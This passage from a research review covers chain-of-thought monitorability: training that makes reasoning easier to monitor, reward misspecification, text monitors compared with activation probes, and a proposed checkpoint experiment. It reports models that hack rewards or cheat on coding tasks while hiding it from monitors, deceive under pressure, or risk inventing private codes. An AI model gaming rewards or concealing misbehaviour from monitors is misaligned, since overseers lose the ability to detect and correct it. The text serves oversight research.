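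The evidence on the second measure is mixed. In earlier tests on open models, OpenAI found that control over the reasoning increased with model size but decreased quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always change this control in the same direction.

### Training that raises the score

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Fu et al., 2026) reports that post-training with RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect, but that the gains depend strongly on the training data.

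Three training methods targeted monitorability directly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on example answers from a copy of itself that had extra instructions to explain how each intervention had affected it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its reasoning disclosed an influence on its answer. In distillation, the model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy with the extra instructions scored every token of the reasoning. The table shows a variant of g-mean² whose true negative rate excludes trials without an intervention, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

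| | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

With two other monitors included, the score rose in all 27 comparisons, although some gains were tiny. When Fu and colleagues used the lower limit for the true positive rate, it rose in 26 of them. The two limits could give opposite results on single tasks. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles with a suggested answer, distillation raised the score by 12 points with the upper limit and lowered it by 6 with the lower one.

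The reinforcement learning reward has the side effect of favouring open deception over honesty. On prompts that pressure the model to deceive, it earns 4 points for deceiving and stating why in its reasoning, loses 2 for deceiving without disclosing the reason, and gets 0 for resisting the pressure and not claiming otherwise.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning makes its own output easier to predict, rather than for any particular behaviour. They give extra weight to the least informative reasoning. A second term penalises changes in which output follows from a given piece of reasoning, so that the model doesn't invent a private code. They tried this on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. This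 raised g-mean² from 0.01 to about 0.36. The model also cheated much less often.

They then trained an ordinary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in the same way. They used a monitor on its text and a probe on its activations to predict, from part of the reasoning, whether the answer would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing gets 50%.

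| | Text: before | Text: after | Probe: before | Probe: after | Probe's lead: before | Probe's lead: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Safe and unsafe cases became easier to tell apart in both kinds of observation, but this training was designed to make the model more monitorable. Both teams also started with models that were already post-trained, so neither result shows the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

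### A faulty reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward was for exceeding it.

| Behaviour that the faulty reward favoured | Answers that hacked the reward | g-mean² | g-mean² after the fix |
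|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Preferring Gemini's answer to an equally good one by Claude | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Writing code that fails some of the tests | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking. The models' reasoning mostly followed the prompt while their answers followed the reward. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times that many words.

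The results show that monitorability is low under the faulty reward, but not that the faulty reward degrades it, which is the title's claim. Models trained on the correct reward never hacked the first two tasks, so those tasks had no hacking to detect and no baseline score for comparison. The results better support the conclusion that a faulty reward can teach a model to misbehave without teaching it to write about the misbehaviour.

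In their fix, another model infers what the reward favours from a sample of answers and their scores. They then repeat the training with this description in half of the prompts. The share of hacking that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also rose, including for models trained on the correct reward.

### A signal that the text lacks

In these experiments, low scores from text could mean that the model had no internal sign of what it was doing. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, also checked the activations. They trained a small Llama model to rely on hints, then tried to detect when a hint had changed its answer, using a language model fine-tuned to read the text and a probe at the answer tokens.

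| AUROC | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In maths, the model often worked out one number and then gave the hinted one. The final answer contradicted the last step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of the others. For common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested, so the hint's influence was harder to detect from the text. When Ferreira and colleagues swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions to create a mismatch, the AUROC of the text monitor rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

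The common-sense questions show a difference that is clearer in the model's activations than in its text. But Ferreira and colleagues compared models that reason in different ways, not the same model before and after assistant training, and they had to teach the models to depend on hints. To answer the question about instruction tuning, someone would have to score a model's text and activations before and after tuning.

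### A test with paired checkpoints

Such a test starts with two states whose labels the researcher knows in advance, such as having grounds for an answer and having to guess. The prompts describe invented people, so the text is the model's only source of information about them. One prompt might read, "Ana was born in Porto. Ben studied in Lyon." The model has grounds for its answer if asked where Ana was born, but has to guess if asked where Ben was born. A second version of the text swaps the two names, so that over the four combinations of text and question, every word appears equally often in both states.

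The researcher gives these prompts to the checkpoints from just before and just after a stage of training, and saves the answers and activations. Olmo 3 would be suitable because its checkpoints are public. For each checkpoint, the researcher trains a new text monitor, which sees the answer but not the prompt, and a new probe. The researcher then tests whether each can identify the state for people who did not appear in its training data.

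The results might look like this.

| AUROC (invented figures) | Text | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model that hides the difference | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Tuned model that has probably merged the states | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the scores follow equally wide bell curves, a text monitor identifies the state correctly about 72% of the time for the base model and 57% for either tuned model. Text alone therefore can't distinguish the two tuned models. In the first, a probe still works as well as it does on the base model, so a developer could monitor the activations or train the model to express the difference. In the second, a monitor of this kind would find little in the text or the activations.

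Measuring the loss requires the base model's scores. If those had also been 0.60 from text and 0.85 from activations, tuning would have hidden nothing, because the base model's text hadn't expressed the difference either. Rubin and colleagues found such a gap early in base training, when a probe could locate an injected concept but the model could not do so in its answers.

### Making the checkpoints comparable

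Base models aren't trained to use the chat format, and tuned models can behave differently without it. The researcher can give both checkpoints the prompts as plain text with a few worked examples, then run the tuned model again with its chat template. Comparing the two plain-text runs shows the effect of the changed weights, and comparing the tuned model's two runs shows the effect of the template. The worked examples should include both confident and doubtful answers, since a base model tends to copy their tone.

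The checkpoints also differ in ability. If the base model often misreads the text about Ana, it may be guessing even when it is labelled as having grounds for its answer. The researcher can keep only the people for whom both checkpoints answer correctly when the text gives the birthplace. Fu and colleagues similarly scored each pair of checkpoints only on problems that qualified for both. The score should not include the answers used for this selection, because luck in the selection would distort it, as it did in the sandbagging test.

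Sampling settings can change measured monitorability without any training. Suppose a model outputs "probably" 60% of the time in one state and 40% in the other. One answer identifies the state 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so 60/40 becomes 69/31 and accuracy rises to 69%. Both checkpoints therefore need the same temperature, number of answers and length limit. Comparing answers of similar length also helps, since longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor.

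### Making the two monitors comparable

A trained probe has an unfair advantage over a text monitor that has only instructions, because the probe has learned from labelled examples. The text monitor should learn from the same examples and be strong enough to detect the information in the text, which is easiest to check by comparing several monitors. In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the probe's lead shrank on all three benchmarks with the stronger text monitor. With the weaker one, GPT-4.1-nano, it barely changed, and on SORRY-Bench it grew slightly, from 7.2 to 7.5 points. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised Mistral's score by 31 points when one monitor read the reasoning and by 9 when another read the same reasoning.

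A stronger monitor can't make up for reasoning that contains no clue. When Yan and Hewitt replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6-Luna as the monitor, scores rose slightly on the word-limit and coding tasks but not on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

The probe needs controls too. Activations typically consist of thousands of numbers per token, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels on a small training set. After training on shuffled labels, it should score about 0.50 on new prompts. If it scores much higher, test prompts may have leaked into training, or the researcher may have picked the best layer after seeing the test results. Testing random directions shows how much of the separation can be found without training. Their layer should be chosen the same way as the probe's, because the best of 60 random results can be high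 by chance.

Prompt style can produce a high score for the wrong reason, as the punctuation in Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts did. With the texts about Ana and Ben, a classifier that counts words scores exactly 0.50, so the probe can't succeed by recognising vocabulary. It could still learn one sentence pattern, so some of the test prompts should be worded differently. Scores can also depend heavily on the dataset. When Ferreira and colleagues moved to another set of common-sense questions, the probe's score for one model that reasons without words fell from 0.78 to 0.53.

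Finally, each score needs a confidence interval. With 100 prompts in each state, an AUROC of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.68. With 1,000, it narrows to about 0.575 to 0.625. These figures assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Guan and colleagues therefore use a two-level bootstrap, which repeatedly samples problems at random and then samples answers within each problem. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher should use the same prompts for both in each draw and compute the difference. Even a narrow interval covers only one training run, and another run of the same recipe might give a different result.

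### When a probe fails

A probe can score low even when the activations still contain the information. In the test above, the prompt determines the state, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a model's activations almost surely preserve the whole prompt. So the activations of the tuned model that scored 0.60 must still contain the information, but it has become harder for a simple probe to extract.

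Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information makes this precise. Let V be the set of predictors that a monitor is able to use. For a state S and activations H, define

H_V(S given H) = the lowest average of −log p(S) that any predictor in V can reach from H,

where p(S) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true state. H_V(S) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see the activations. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

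I_V(H → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S given H).

If the two states are equally common and logarithms are to base 2, H_V(S) is one bit. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is the ordinary mutual information.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random. The coordinates are equal in state A and opposite in state B. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, has an AUROC of 0.50 for any choice of weights, and the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. A probe that multiplies the coordinates gets 1 in state A and −1 in state B, so it is always right, and the usable information for it is 1 bit. If a later layer multiplies the coordinates, a linear probe on that layer will also succeed, although the layer has added no information.

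Training could undo that multiplication, and a linear probe would then fail even though the model had lost no information. A researcher who finds a low score should therefore try other layers and positions, more training examples and small non-linear probes before concluding that the states have merged. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of probe used.

Comparing a probe with a text monitor can also reveal the probe's limits. By the data-processing inequality, text can't contain more information about the state than the activations that produced it, so if a text monitor beats a probe, the probe is missing information that the activations contain. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted both to the reasoning on maths problems, the text monitor usually did better for the model that reasoned in words, and the probe usually did better for the models that reasoned without words.

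The same definition applies to readers of text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that explains itself honestly in French to a monitor that can't read French. The monitor can't use any of the information, even though all of it may be there. Text can also leave out information that the monitor doesn't need. If a model multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its account of its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in that fact can still follow it.

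### When a probe succeeds

A high probe score shows that a probe can read the state, but the model may not use it. In the example of Ana and Ben, the activations might record whether the text gives the person's birthplace, while the model guesses the same way in both cases. Calling this hidden uncertainty would be a mistake, because the recorded fact never affected the answer.

To test whether a probe's direction affects a model's answers, a researcher can take two matched prompts, one from each state, and swap the part of their activations that lies along that direction, leaving the rest unchanged. Unlike strong steering, a swap stays within the range that the model normally produces. The researcher can then compare the effect with that of equal-sized swaps along random directions. If swapping along the probe's direction changes the base model's answers but not the tuned model's, training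 has probably weakened the link between the state and the text. If it changes neither model's answers, the probe may have found something that neither model uses.

A swap that has no effect isn't conclusive either, because a model can represent the same information in more than one direction, as Llorente-Saguer found for harm. The researcher would have to swap every direction that reveals the state, then train a new probe to check whether any remain.
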